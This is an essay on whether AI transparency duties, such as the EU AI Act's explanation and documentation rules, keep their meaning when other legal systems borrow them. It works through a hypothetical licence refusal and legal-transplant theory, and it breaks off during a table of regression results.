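# Why AI transparency duties may not transfer cleanly between legal systems

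## What AI transparency duties are and what it means to borrow a law

An AI transparency duty is a legal obligation to disclose, label, document or explain something about an AI system or its use. For example, a company may have to tell people they are chatting with a machine, or a bank may have to tell a customer why its software turned down a loan. The European Union, China and a number of US states have enacted such rules, and legislators often take wording from one another. Almost every AI law so far treats transparency as a central principle, as Müller notes in *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence*, but lawyers have not agreed on what the word means in this field.

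Suppose two countries enact the same law, word for word. When a public body refuses someone something based on an AI system's output, the law gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In each country, a woman applies to her city for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI system advises against it, and the city refuses, saying only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest.

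In the first country, the applicant has a right to the specific grounds for her refusal. The city never gave any, so a court annuls the refusal and the city has to decide on her application again. The judge will not consider reasons that the city's lawyers worked out afterwards. In the second country, the city gives her a page on how the program works in general, and the courts accept this as an explanation. She still sues over the missing reasons. The city's lawyers supply some during the trial and the judge finds them sound, so the refusal stays in force even though she formally wins.

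Both countries are fictional, but their courts behave much as real ones would. *The Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) examines how eleven legal systems would treat almost exactly this refusal. Wang's account of China resembles the first country, and the Dutch account resembles the end of the trial in the second. The sentence is shortened from *Article 86* of the AI Act, the general AI law that the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission publishes the full wording online.

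### Who receives the information

Article 86 requires an organisation that uses a "high-risk" AI system to explain decisions based on that system to the **person affected**. A system is high-risk if it is used in an area that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit. A duty of this kind, owed to one person about one decision, is an explanation duty.

Other transparency duties are owed to the **public**. Since 2 August 2026, for example, anyone who publishes a deepfake in the EU has had to tell viewers that it is one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency of AI-generated content* summarise the rules. Publishers must disclose this even if nobody asks, and the information doesn't concern a decision about the viewer.

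The **business customer** is a less obvious recipient. A developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy and known risks, among other things, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 13*. This duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for a second group, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

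Finally, some duties require disclosure to the **regulator**. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, must keep technical documentation on training and testing and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This duty applies from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*.

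The same facts can reach some of these audiences and not others. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers give their documentation to the AI Office and to firms that build products on the model. The public may get part of it, a summary or nothing, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), although developers must publish a summary of the training content. Firms that build on a model can also complain to the Commission if its developer breaks these rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

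The audiences also depend on one another. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes the AI Act's duties on "providers", who develop a system, from those on "deployers", who use it professionally. A city that bought its licensing program can explain only as much as the vendor has let it understand. So a legislature that copies Article 86 but leaves out Article 13 may create a right that deployers cannot honour, even if they want to.

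Transparency duties can also be sorted by method. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) does this for 157 transparency requirements in 129 enacted and proposed AI rules from Europe, the United States and Canada. Assessments of a system's likely effects made up 35% of the requirements, disclosures 27%, audits 16% and inventories of systems in use 13%, with small remainders for human oversight and for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The sample is 90% American, and more than half of the rules were not in force, so the figures mostly show what American lawmakers wanted. Sorting by recipient suits a comparison of legal systems better, because the recipient is usually the one who can complain when the information never arrives. The method alone doesn't identify the recipient, since an audit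 might go to a regulator, to a customer or onto a website.

### What a court can do, and where the law binds

A court that finds an official decision unlawful often does not correct the decision itself. In England and Wales, a judge conducting a judicial review examines how a public body reached its decision and does not substitute a better conclusion. Judiciary UK's *Judicial review* explains that the body may be able to make the same decision again, so long as it does so lawfully. The law firm Blake Morgan's *What is a judicial review* lists the orders available: the court can quash a decision and send it back, forbid a body to exceed its powers, or compel it to carry out a duty. Courts rarely award damages.

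Zußner and Wang and their colleagues describe different rules in other legal systems. An Austrian administrative court that finds the reasons inadequate has to decide the application itself. A German authority may add missing reasons later, but only if it actually acted on them. A Dutch court can annul the refusal but leave its legal effects in place, as happened to the applicant in the second country. For a kiosk applicant, these differences can matter more than the wording of the right to an explanation.

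All of this belongs to public law, which governs dealings between the state and the people under it. Private law governs dealings among people and companies, such as contracts, property and compensation for harm. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a British government guide for officials, contrasts judicial review, which challenges the lawfulness of what a public authority did or failed to do, with a civil claim, in which one person may be seeking money from another. Officials generally have to justify their decisions far more often than private businesses do.

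AI transparency duties apply on both sides of that line, since Article 86 covers a city and a private lender alike. In a private dispute in Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, called "CK" in the court papers, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. There was no official decision for a court to quash. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the credit scorer to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*. The scorer disclosed some of it and withheld the rest as a trade secret.

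Lawyers also divide countries into common-law systems, such as England and most of the United States, where past judgments bind later courts, and civil-law systems, such as France and Germany, where judges, at least in theory, apply comprehensive codes. This division probably doesn't predict how well borrowed rules of administrative law will transfer from one country to another. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, reports that more than a hundred scholars compared European administrative laws and found the division of little use for describing how those laws arose and developed. The kiosk case is consistent with her report. Austria, Germany and the Netherlands are all civil-law countries, but their courts would handle the missing reasons in three different ways.

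The distinction between binding law and soft law matters more here. A court or regulator can enforce binding law but not soft law, which includes guidance, codes and strategies. Soft law often accompanies binding law. For example, the AI Act's labelling rules bind companies, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* offer practical advice on how to follow them. Soft law can also stand alone, as with Spain's 2021 charter of digital rights, an example Ferrari Zumbini gives. Müller quotes another, the recommendation on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It asks those who develop and use AI to provide information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. That sounds much like Article 86, but no applicant can take a city to court under the recommendation, and a government can sign up to it without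 changing any statute. Wide support for the principle is therefore weak evidence that countries agree on a duty.

### Legal transplants and three tests of agreement

Lawyers call the movement of a rule or institution from one legal system into another a legal transplant, a term the Scottish scholar Alan Watson introduced in the 1970s. The borrowing can range from a loosely imitated idea to a copied paragraph. American local governments sometimes copy one another's rules almost exactly. Sloane and Wüllhorst point to the surveillance-technology rules of Oakland, Berkeley, Davis and Santa Clara County in California, which all centre on a policy on use and an annual report. Those places share a state supreme court, but two countries normally have no court in common, so asking whether they "have the same law" raises several questions at once.

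**Agreement in text** means the two laws use the same words. **Agreement in meaning** means courts and officials interpret those words the same way. **Agreement in practice** means that people in similar positions under the two laws get similar information and a similar chance of changing the outcome.

Trade lawyers have long dealt with countries that share a legal text but interpret it differently. The Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, a 1980 United Nations treaty, gives its members one set of rules for cross-border sales. It had 79 members when Flechtner (2014) wrote *Uniformity and Politics*. Flechtner writes that the drafters knew a shared text would also need a shared interpretation, because ordinary national courts and arbitrators apply the treaty and no supreme court stands above them. They therefore instructed judges to have regard to "the need to promote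 uniformity in its application". Flechtner stresses how mild this instruction is, since it makes uniformity one factor among several. His example is a seller's standard terms, where judges bring different national habits to the treaty. Germany's highest civil court held in 2001 that a seller who mentions its terms without attaching them has not made them part of the contract, while American law increasingly accepts terms that the buyer first sees after paying.

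The EU does have a court that can settle such differences, and CK's case went there. The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which applies in identical words in every member state. Austria's legislature had added a clause, reproduced in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, saying that the right of access generally does not exist where an answer would endanger a trade secret. In *Case C-203/22* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that blanket exclusion and required a case-by-case weighing of the secret against the right. If Austria had merely copied this wording from a foreign law, no outside court could have corrected its reading.

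In the kiosk case, the text is identical in both countries, but its meaning is not. One country's courts read "main elements of the decision" as the grounds for deciding against this applicant, while the other's read it as an outline of the program. Real lawyers differ in much the same way. The German contributors writing alongside Zußner and Wang hold that an authority would have to explain the factors that determined the individual decision. The American contributors also insist on the actual reasons, but they expect that the applicant would more likely receive documentation or a generic explanation than source code or data.

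The failure in practice has a separate cause. Whether a city may produce its reasons during the trial depends on each country's general rules of administrative procedure, which the second country did not borrow along with the sentence. Even if its courts adopted the first country's reading, the applicant would get a better explanation, but the refusal would stand and the city would not have to reconsider it. This is why Ferrari Zumbini and her colleagues give lawyers from each system the same invented facts and ask what would happen, considering court rulings and administrative habits as well as statutes. Their method can also reveal agreement where the texts differ. China's licensing law and the EU's treaties share no sentence about giving reasons, yet the contributors for both systems think a court could annul the kiosk refusal and disregard the late reasons.

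Scholars of borrowed law would disagree about what happens when one country copies another's AI transparency duty. Some would expect transparency duties to converge, because countries face the same problem and large companies prefer to follow one set of rules. Others would expect the borrowed rule to change its meaning in its new home and disturb the law around it. The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner called such a rule a "legal irritant". A third group would expect results to depend on the receiving country, above all on whether it adapted the rule or was already familiar with something like it. The three groups also disagree about whether the same words can keep their meaning before a different court, whether the rule or local conditions are to blame for a disappointing result, and whether a company's worldwide standard can make national differences unimportant.

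## The case that transparency duties will converge

Lawmakers have long copied foreign law, and the case for convergence begins with how often this has worked. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, built a theory on it. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), he rejected the view, held by many lawyers, that a country's law grows out of its own society and so would fit another badly. In *Comparative Law and Legal Change* (1978), he wrote of the "apparent ease" with which rules pass from one society to another, and added that any changes along the way often matter little.

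### Why borrowing works

One of Watson's examples is Turkey, which replaced most of its law in the 1920s. It took its civil code and civil procedure from Switzerland, its commercial law and criminal procedure from Germany, its criminal law from Italy and its administrative law from France. In *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe* (2001), Watson traces the Swiss part largely to the education of Mahmut Esad Bozkurt, the main draftsman of the civil code, who had studied in Switzerland and knew Swiss law. Turkey borrowed Swiss judgments and academic writing along with the code. German-speaking professors who found refuge in Turkey before the Second World War taught through interpreters, and many of their Turkish assistants later became influential professors.

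The Swiss code that Turkey adopted in the 1920s stayed in force until 2002, although Turkish society then had little in common with Swiss society. This suggests that law doesn't have to fit its society to succeed. Some parts of the code did fail, though. Aslan (2005) found in *Rückfahrkarte* that the Turkish people largely ignored the Swiss rules on marriage.

Watson attributes this to lawyers, who run the law according to their own habits, with only loose control from the society around them. In a chapter again called *Legal Transplants*, he adds that borrowing spares lawmakers the trouble of thinking. Hoeflich (1987) describes a two-step process in *Law, Society, and Reception*, a review of Watson's theory. Public demand grows until a king, judge or legislature makes a rule. Professional lawyers then preserve and develop that rule within their own tradition, and the public has little further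 say. Hoeflich checked this against the Germanic kingdoms that replaced Roman rule in western Europe and found that it largely held. The Visigoths put Roman rules into their own codes, and lawyers in what became France and Germany still cited those codes after the Visigothic kingdom had fallen. Hoeflich suggests that citing Roman law made a jurist look learned and was easier than writing a new rule.

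AI transparency seems to fit this theory well. The drafters are a small group of specialised lawyers, their countries have no old rules on the subject, and the EU has published a finished text. An official who studied in Brussels might turn to the AI Act much as Bozkurt turned to the Swiss code. But Watson gives no reason to expect every country to borrow from the same place. Turkey borrowed from four countries, and in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formats* (1995) Watson argued that lawmakers' own legal culture determines which systems they borrow from. A country could take its explanation duty from the EU and its labelling rules from China.

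Watson also never claimed that a borrowed rule works exactly as it did at home. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand had argued that transplants are impossible because a rule's meaning does not survive the move into another legal culture. Watson answered that identical rules make two systems much more alike, even where interpretation differs. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, grants that lawyers borrow readily but argues that the rule takes on a new meaning in the new system and changes that system too.

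The French civil code of 1804 gives some support to each of them. Napoleon imposed it on much of Europe, and after his defeat most countries kept it or enacted a modified version, partly because its loose wording made it easy to adapt, according to Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*. But French lawyers turned one of its articles into a broad system of strict liability (liability without fault) for damage caused by things in a person's custody. Italian and Dutch lawyers did not, and foreign lawyers often followed the code's wording more closely than the French did.

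The history is therefore strong evidence that the texts of laws will converge and weaker evidence that their meanings will. Whether practice converges probably depends on how many people have to change their behaviour. A marriage law works only if couples throughout the country follow it. Likewise, a duty to explain decisions depends on every licensing office and bank branch, whereas a duty to write technical documentation falls on a small number of companies with legal departments.

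### Different rules with the same result

Countries may also arrive at the same result without copying one another. The German comparative lawyer Konrad Zweigert held that all societies face similar needs and must have some institution that meets each of them. Lawyers call institutions that meet the same need functionally equivalent. Zweigert advised researchers who find no equivalent abroad to check whether their question was too narrow.

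Michaels uses ownership as an example in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*. In some legal systems a buyer becomes the owner as soon as the parties agree, and in others only when the seller hands the thing over. These rules conflict on paper, but the outcomes of particular disputes are remarkably similar. In both kinds of system, the agreement settles disputes between buyer and seller, while the handover settles disputes with outsiders unless the outsider knew about the sale.

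Many comparative lawyers add that industrial countries are growing more alike, and that their legal problems and solutions will therefore do the same. AI seems to fit this pattern. Lenders in many countries use automated credit scoring, and a customer who is turned down will want to know why wherever she lives. One country might require the lender to explain, another might give her a right to see her file, and a third might have an ombudsman who can demand the reasons. The kiosk case offers some support, since the Chinese and EU contributors expected the same outcome from laws that share no wording.

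Watson would not have accepted this argument. According to Teubner, he thought that neither similar economies nor equivalent functions affected whether a transplant succeeds. The functional argument even weakens the case for copying. Michaels points out that if two systems already produce similar results, a uniform text brings only formal improvements, and lawyers have to learn it. He gives this as one reason practitioners have shown so little interest in the UN sales convention.

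The functional argument has a more serious weakness as a forecast. Comparative lawyers who use this method compare only institutions that respond to the same problem, so they are bound to find a shared problem. Michaels accepts that this is circular and defends it as a way of interpreting foreign law, but a circular finding can't be evidence that two countries will treat a rejected loan applicant alike.

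Michaels also insists that equivalence is not similarity. Accident insurance and the right to sue a careless driver both compensate victims, but they differ in how well they deter careless driving. Similarly, a confidential file for a regulator and a published summary may both help expose a dangerous AI model, but journalists can read only the summary. Whether two transparency duties are equivalent depends on the purpose used to compare them.

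Functional equivalence gives a reason not to dismiss soft law merely because nobody can enforce it. Michaels describes a trade dispute over semiconductors in which European governments complained that Japan was preventing its companies from exporting chips below certain costs. Japan answered that it was merely monitoring them. The trade panel held that the measures' formal character was irrelevant because they worked as mandatory restrictions would. If companies treat a ministry's AI guidance as an order, that guidance may produce as much disclosure as a statute would.

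### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that, when five conditions hold, the EU spreads its rules around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. This mechanism for convergence doesn't depend on lawyers' habits or shared problems.

Bradford's mechanism requires a market large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU market probably is large enough for the big American AI developers. But a Canadian city's licensing office and a lender that operates only in Brazil have no European customers to lose. The mechanism does not reach them directly, although they are the kind of organisation that owes explanations.

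The government must have the regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers, to enforce its rules. The EU now has the AI Office, but nobody can judge yet how well the EU will enforce the duty to supply instructions with high-risk systems, because that duty has not taken effect.

Its standards must also be **strict**. A company that meets the strictest rule then meets all the others, so it can sell one version of its product everywhere. This works for limits on pesticide residue because every country's rule is a number on the same scale. But transparency duties often differ in who receives the information, in which case no rule is the strictest. For example, a developer that gives the AI Office a thorough confidential file has not met another country's duty to publish a safety report.

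The rules must apply to targets that cannot move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave when regulation becomes a burden, with consumers, who stay. AI transparency duties meet this condition well because the people they protect, such as a loan applicant in Vienna, remain in Europe even if a developer moves its headquarters elsewhere.

Finally, it must be impractical to **split the product by market**. This condition is the most important in the theory because it explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide while others follow a different rule in each country. A developer usually trains and tests a model once, so it makes sense to write one set of documentation. But the company can easily send that documentation only to European authorities, show a label only to users in the EU, or send a letter of explanation only to European customers. The Brussels Effect should therefore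 be stronger for writing information than for releasing it.

The effect described so far is the **de facto** Brussels Effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU. In the **de jure** Brussels Effect, other states enact similar rules. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that already pays to comply with EU rules has a reason to lobby its own government to impose them on competitors that sell only at home. But a legislature can also copy the AI Act before any local company complies with it, for the reasons Watson gave, and a company can follow EU rules worldwide even if its own government passes no similar law.

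Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the proposed AI Act and tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of it. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Their forecast is useful because it came before the law, but it covered the Act as a whole, including its rules on how companies build their systems. A company may find it hard to maintain a separate European version of a hiring program but easy to keep a separate European help page about it.

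### Whether evidence from private law carries over

Watson's evidence is mostly about private law. *Legal Transplants* deals largely with subjects such as contract, sale, ownership and compensation for harm, though there are exceptions, such as the capital laws that the Massachusetts colonists based on the Bible. Hoeflich also notes that, in Watson's theory, lawyers' traditions shape private law in particular.

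Most AI transparency duties need a public authority to enforce or perform them, whereas two merchants can use a borrowed sales rule if they have a court to go to. A duty to give documentation to a regulator achieves nothing in a country whose regulator has no staff able to read it. Unlike merchants, governments also have a motive to resist, because a duty to explain official decisions restricts the government that adopts it. In *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, Mousourakis (2013) rejects the idea that transplants are impossible but warns that differences in courts and legal procedure often prevent a country from adopting a foreign rule without important changes.

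Some of the history does concern public authority. Turkey borrowed administrative law from France along with its private law from Switzerland. Hoeflich describes how the Ostrogothic rulers of Italy adopted Roman rules on buildings, roads and monuments because they had inherited public works that their own law did not cover. A government that has just bought its first AI system is in a similar position. Many transparency duties also apply between private parties, as in CK's dispute with the credit scorer. Bradford's theory, moreover, is about regulation.

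So the objection does little to weaken the claim that countries will copy one another's texts, but it casts more doubt on whether the copied duties will work alike, especially where an official has to give the explanation or a regulator has to use the information. The administrative procedure acts of European countries are better evidence on that question than anything in Watson's books.

### What should happen if this position is right

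Watson's examples unfolded over decades or centuries, so a few years of disagreement between AI laws could not refute him. The direction of change is a fairer test. If the case for convergence is right, these things should happen:

1. **Text.** More countries will enact transparency duties, and they will take most of the wording from a few models, above all the EU's. Countries with no earlier law of this kind will borrow about as readily as the rest. It would count against the position if legislatures mostly drafted their own duties, or copied the EU's and then removed them.
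2. **Meaning.** Courts in different countries will move towards similar readings of phrases such as "meaningful information about the logic involved". It would count against the position if courts settled on different readings of the same words and kept to them.
3. **Practice.** People whom an AI system has helped to turn down will get similar information and a similar chance of changing the outcome, even in countries whose laws use different words. It would count against the position if applicants in countries with the same text kept getting different results.
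4. **Companies.** Large developers will give customers and the public outside the EU the same documentation, labels and explanations that EU law requires, including where no local law asks for them. It would count against the position if they wrote the information once and then released it only in Europe.

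## The case that a borrowed rule changes its meaning

Otto Kahn-Freund, Pierre Legrand and Gunther Teubner all accepted that lawmakers can easily copy wording from another legal system. Each doubted that the wording would have the same effect in its new setting, but for different reasons, which lead to different predictions about AI transparency duties.

### Rules tied to political power

Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, placed every legal rule somewhere between a carburettor and a kidney. A mechanic who moves a carburettor to another car only has to fit it properly, while a surgeon who transplants a kidney has to worry that the body will reject it. A limit on a shipowner's liability is close to the carburettor, and a country's way of organising its courts is close to the kidney.

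The French philosopher Montesquieu thought one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence, because they depended on its climate, religion, economy, customs and government. Kahn-Freund argued that industry, cities and mass media had since weakened most of these obstacles but that politics had become a bigger one. He therefore told lawmakers to ask how closely a foreign rule was linked to the distribution of power in its home country, which included both the constitution and the influence of organised groups such as trade unions, employers and churches.

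Divorce was a good test because few subjects are closer to a people's customs. England nevertheless took even details of its divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland still banned divorce, and Kahn-Freund attributed this to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

Court procedure was much harder to transfer. Nineteenth-century liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany, where lawyers hated it because it upset the usual division of power between judges and advocates. Both countries later replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people. Switzerland unified almost all its private and criminal law, but each canton kept its own civil procedure.

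A borrowed rule can also lose its remedy. Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 protected workers against dismissal for trade union activity, an idea from American law. In the United States, the authorities could order the employer to reinstate the worker. A British tribunal could order only compensation, partly because of an old English doctrine that courts do not force people to continue an employment contract. The second country in the kiosk example likewise borrowed a right without the procedure behind it.

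The same Act also followed American law in treating agreements between unions and employers as contracts. American agreements were formal documents, usually for a single plant, while British ones were often just a stage in continuing negotiations. Kahn-Freund expected this part of the Act to fail. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974, which fits his forecast, but the government had also changed by then.

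Kahn-Freund also reported exceptions. Many continental countries copied the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and Britain set up industrial tribunals on a continental pattern in 1964. So institutions that check public power can move between legal systems. He said only that this takes favourable conditions, so his test is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

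On this test, a rule on labelling deepfakes should be easy to borrow, since it hardly affects the balance between courts, officials and organised interests. A duty on a ministry to justify its decisions before an independent judge should be much harder to borrow. Rules that leave policy choices to a regulator may also change when borrowed. Kahn-Freund pointed out that an American commission could take decisions for which a British government should have to answer to Parliament.

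### Whether meaning can travel at all

Legrand's claim is more radical, because it covers every rule. *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article on the impossibility of legal transplants, argues that a rule consists of its words and the meaning its interpreters give them. That meaning depends on beliefs the interpreters already hold, often without noticing. Legrand thought that English children were common-law lawyers in the making long before they considered law school. On this definition, a country can import only a rule's words, because its own lawyers supply the meaning.

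Much of the quarrel with Watson is therefore about what to call a rule, since Legrand did not deny that forms of words migrate.

Legrand's definition also has the awkward consequence that a country's own statutes become different rules as its judges change, since he allowed that an interpretation would have been different in another period as well as in another place. Something like this happened to the French civil code, whose interpretation Graziadei considers no more predictable in France than abroad. If meaning changes everywhere, a lawmaker needs to know how much it will change and whether that will affect who wins a case, and Legrand's argument doesn't help much with either question.

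Teubner had three objections of his own to Legrand's theory. First, he doubted that anyone who starts from the claim that each rule reflects a whole culture could explain in detail how law and culture affect each other. Second, he asked how Legrand would explain the many legal institutions that Western societies have taken from one another quickly and smoothly. Legrand could reply that their meaning changed too, but then his theory gives no way to distinguish a smooth transfer from a failed one. Third, Teubner thought that Legrand paid too little attention to divisions within a society. Law, business, politics and science each have their own way of reasoning, so a German banker may understand a British banker better than either understands a judge.

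### Good faith in Britain

Teubner kept Kahn-Freund's scale, which had mainly measured a rule's ties to politics, and added its ties to the economy, technology, health, science and culture. When these ties are loose, a country can borrow a rule fairly easily, although its judges still have to fit it into their own style of reasoning. When the ties are tight, the new rule also disturbs business or politics. Companies and politicians respond in their own way, and the courts then have to deal with the response.

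Teubner called a borrowed rule an "irritant" because he thought the word "transplant" wrongly suggests that a legal system either accepts a rule unchanged or rejects it.

His example was the phrase "good faith". Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it tilts the contract significantly against the consumer. The United Kingdom put this wording into its regulations in 1994, although English law had no general duty of good faith. Two years earlier, in Walford v Miles, the country's highest court had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

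In Germany, judges had long used the good-faith principle to adapt the rigid civil code of 1900 to the upheavals of the twentieth century, while professors organised the judgments into an elaborate system. Courts could use good faith to stop someone from abusing a contractual right, to add duties to a contract, such as a duty to share information, or even to rewrite a contract after a drastic change in circumstances.

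Teubner expected English lawyers to do without such a system and instead examine the facts closely to work out what good faith required in common relationships, such as those between landlord and tenant or doctor and patient.

Teubner expected the economy to make a bigger difference. German companies tended to cooperate over long periods, and business associations helped coordinate their markets. This gave employees and suppliers a lot of freedom, and the courts used good faith to limit the risk that someone would exploit it. British companies had shorter financial horizons, stricter hierarchies and more competition. Teubner thought they would show "cool indifference" to a German-style duty to cooperate. He expected good faith to affect them only if British judges turned it into a prohibition that limited what powerful companies may do to weaker parties.

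German judges could often rely on standard terms that reflected negotiations between business associations and other interest groups. Such negotiations were rare in Britain, so British judges would have to decide for themselves what was fair to consumers.

This is why Teubner expected a clause meant to make national laws more uniform to produce new differences between them. A judge who applies a good-faith clause has to consider what counts as fair conduct in the surrounding economy, and economies differ, so Teubner predicted "contradictory decisions in apparently equal cases".

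The argument is stronger when a rule's wording is vague. Judges have little room to reinterpret a rule that gives consumers fourteen days to cancel. In AI law, they would have about as little room with a fixed technical format for marking generated images, but much more with a right to a "meaningful" explanation.

### What the British courts did

The House of Lords, then the highest court, first considered the clause in *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank Plc* (2001). The bank's standard loan contract let it keep charging interest after a court had ordered a defaulting borrower to repay in instalments. The judges' opinions, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Mortgage Clauses*, describe a couple who had borrowed about £3,400. A court ordered them to pay £4.18 a month. At that rate, they would have needed 78 years to clear the judgment debt, with interest still building up on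 top. The trial judge found the interest term fair, the Court of Appeal found it partly unfair, and the House of Lords agreed with the trial judge.

Lord Bingham acknowledged that the EU's member states had no common concept of good faith, but he thought the test clear enough that the House had no need to ask the European Court of Justice what it meant. In his view, good faith required "fair and open dealing", which meant that a company must not hide traps in its terms or take advantage of a customer's poverty, inexperience or weak bargaining position. He remarked that the idea was not wholly foreign to British lawyers, since the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield had championed it, and that several of the factors to be weighed already appeared in a British statute of 1977.

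Much of this fits Teubner's forecast. The judges connected the European phrase to English materials and looked at the position of a typical borrower instead of building a doctrinal system. They treated good faith as a limit on a company's terms rather than a duty to cooperate. The economic disturbance he predicted is harder to find, since First National Bank kept its term and more than 30 other lenders used similar ones.

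The case does not establish that British and German law ended up further apart. Lord Steyn, another of the judges, insisted that the directive's concepts needed a meaning independent of national law, and he drew on a commentary to a set of European contract principles. Testing Teubner's claim would require knowing how a German court would have ruled on the same interest term. Even a different German ruling would not by itself show that national legal culture was responsible, because the English courts also disagreed among themselves about the term.

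Teubner thought that good faith might also change English contract law in the long run. *Evolution or Revolution?* (2002), a case note, described the First National Bank judgment as the start of "an evolution in the common law of contract". But Piers's *Good Faith in English Law* (2011), based on research up to April 2010, found that English courts and scholars mostly still rejected a general principle of good faith. Courts instead dealt with unfairness through specific rules that often had a similar effect to such a principle.

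In 2013, a High Court judge went further in Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation. He held that a distribution contract contained an implied duty of honesty, and suggested that some long-term business relationships call for more openness and cooperation than a simple sale. He did not recognise a general duty for all commercial contracts. He mentioned the consumer regulations as one way good faith had already entered English law, but he also relied on developments in other common-law countries. Teubner had expected a similar doctrine, built up from types of relationship, but it took fifteen years to appear, and the directive was at most one of its causes.

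### The same word in different doctrines

"Explanation" is about as vague as "good faith", and most legal systems already have a doctrine that a judge could apply to it. If Teubner is right, judges will interpret the word through whichever doctrine local lawyers find most familiar. Judges who regularly review officials' reasons may treat an explanation as a statement of reasons and annul a decision that lacks one. Judges who meet the word mainly in loan disputes may treat it as consumer information, for which a clear leaflet is enough. In systems where lawyers think first of access to files, the applicant may receive records and have to work out the reasons herself.

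A borrowed rule will probably change the surrounding law too. If a city has to explain refusals that software recommended but not those an official reached alone, people refused by an official alone will ask why they have fewer rights, and a court may extend the duty to them. A lender might switch to a simpler scoring model that is easier to explain, or have an employee sign off on every refusal in the hope of escaping the duty. Judges would then have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, and they would probably draw on their own law to do it.

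Teubner's argument would be weaker if courts that share no higher court came to require much the same explanation, especially if their older doctrines on official reasons still differed. Conflicting early judgments would not prove him right, since judges in a single country often disagree about what a new phrase means. Lasting disagreement that followed the older doctrines would be stronger evidence, because one could then predict a country's reading of "explanation" from how its courts treated unexplained decisions before AI.

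## The case that results depend on the receiving country

In the nineteenth century, Colombia and Japan both took their commercial law from Europe. Colombia copied Spain's 1829 code almost blindly. One of its few changes was to drop the requirement that the state approve new corporations, a rule still common across Europe. When Colombia revised the code on the Chilean model at the end of the century, it made state approval compulsory, although most other countries had relaxed the rule by then. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change. Japan reorganised its courts first and introduced Western rules piecemeal through judgments. It then drafted codes based on French law, switched to German law as its main model and left room for local custom.

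In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard argue that how countries received foreign law matters more than whose law they received. They were responding to economists led by Rafael La Porta, who had sorted countries into English, French, German and Scandinavian legal families and found that common-law countries protected investors best. Some readers concluded from that finding that poor countries should import the common law.

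### Why a law needs users

Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people can only use a law if they understand the concepts behind it. Even "do not steal" leaves questions open, such as whether it covers someone who grazes too many animals on common land. If a borrowed rule makes sense to people, they will rely on it and want the state to pay for courts that enforce it. Judges and lawyers can then develop the rule through the disputes they handle. If the rule makes little sense locally, officials ignore it or apply it in ways that defeat its purpose, and people lose trust in the institutions behind it and use them even less. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms adopted the label "limited liability company" but remained unincorporated family businesses.

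To test this, the study reused La Porta's forty-nine non-socialist countries. It classed ten as "origins" because they had developed their law mostly at home: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other thirty-nine were "transplants". A transplant counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, as Japan, Argentina and Chile had, or if its population already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia and Canada did. Eleven transplants were receptive, and the other twenty-eight, including Colombia, India, Kenya, Spain and Turkey, were not.

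A country could adapt a law without rewriting it if it made an informed choice among the alternatives. By this definition, a legislature that copied Article 86 of the AI Act word for word after careful study could be more receptive than one that changed the wording carelessly.

### What the regressions found

The study measured how well each legal system worked with five ratings out of ten, covering 1980 to 1995. It combined them into an index called legality, using the weights that captured as much as possible of the variation in all five:

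Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk of contract repudiation

The average score was about 16 out of a maximum of about 22. Berkowitz and colleagues then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature of a country raises or lowers its score when the other features stay the same.

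| Feature | Effect on legality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 16.731 | 0.943 |
| Unreceptive transplant | −3.017 | 0.958 |
| French legal family | −2.060 | 0.679 |
| OECD member | +4.271 | 0.929 |

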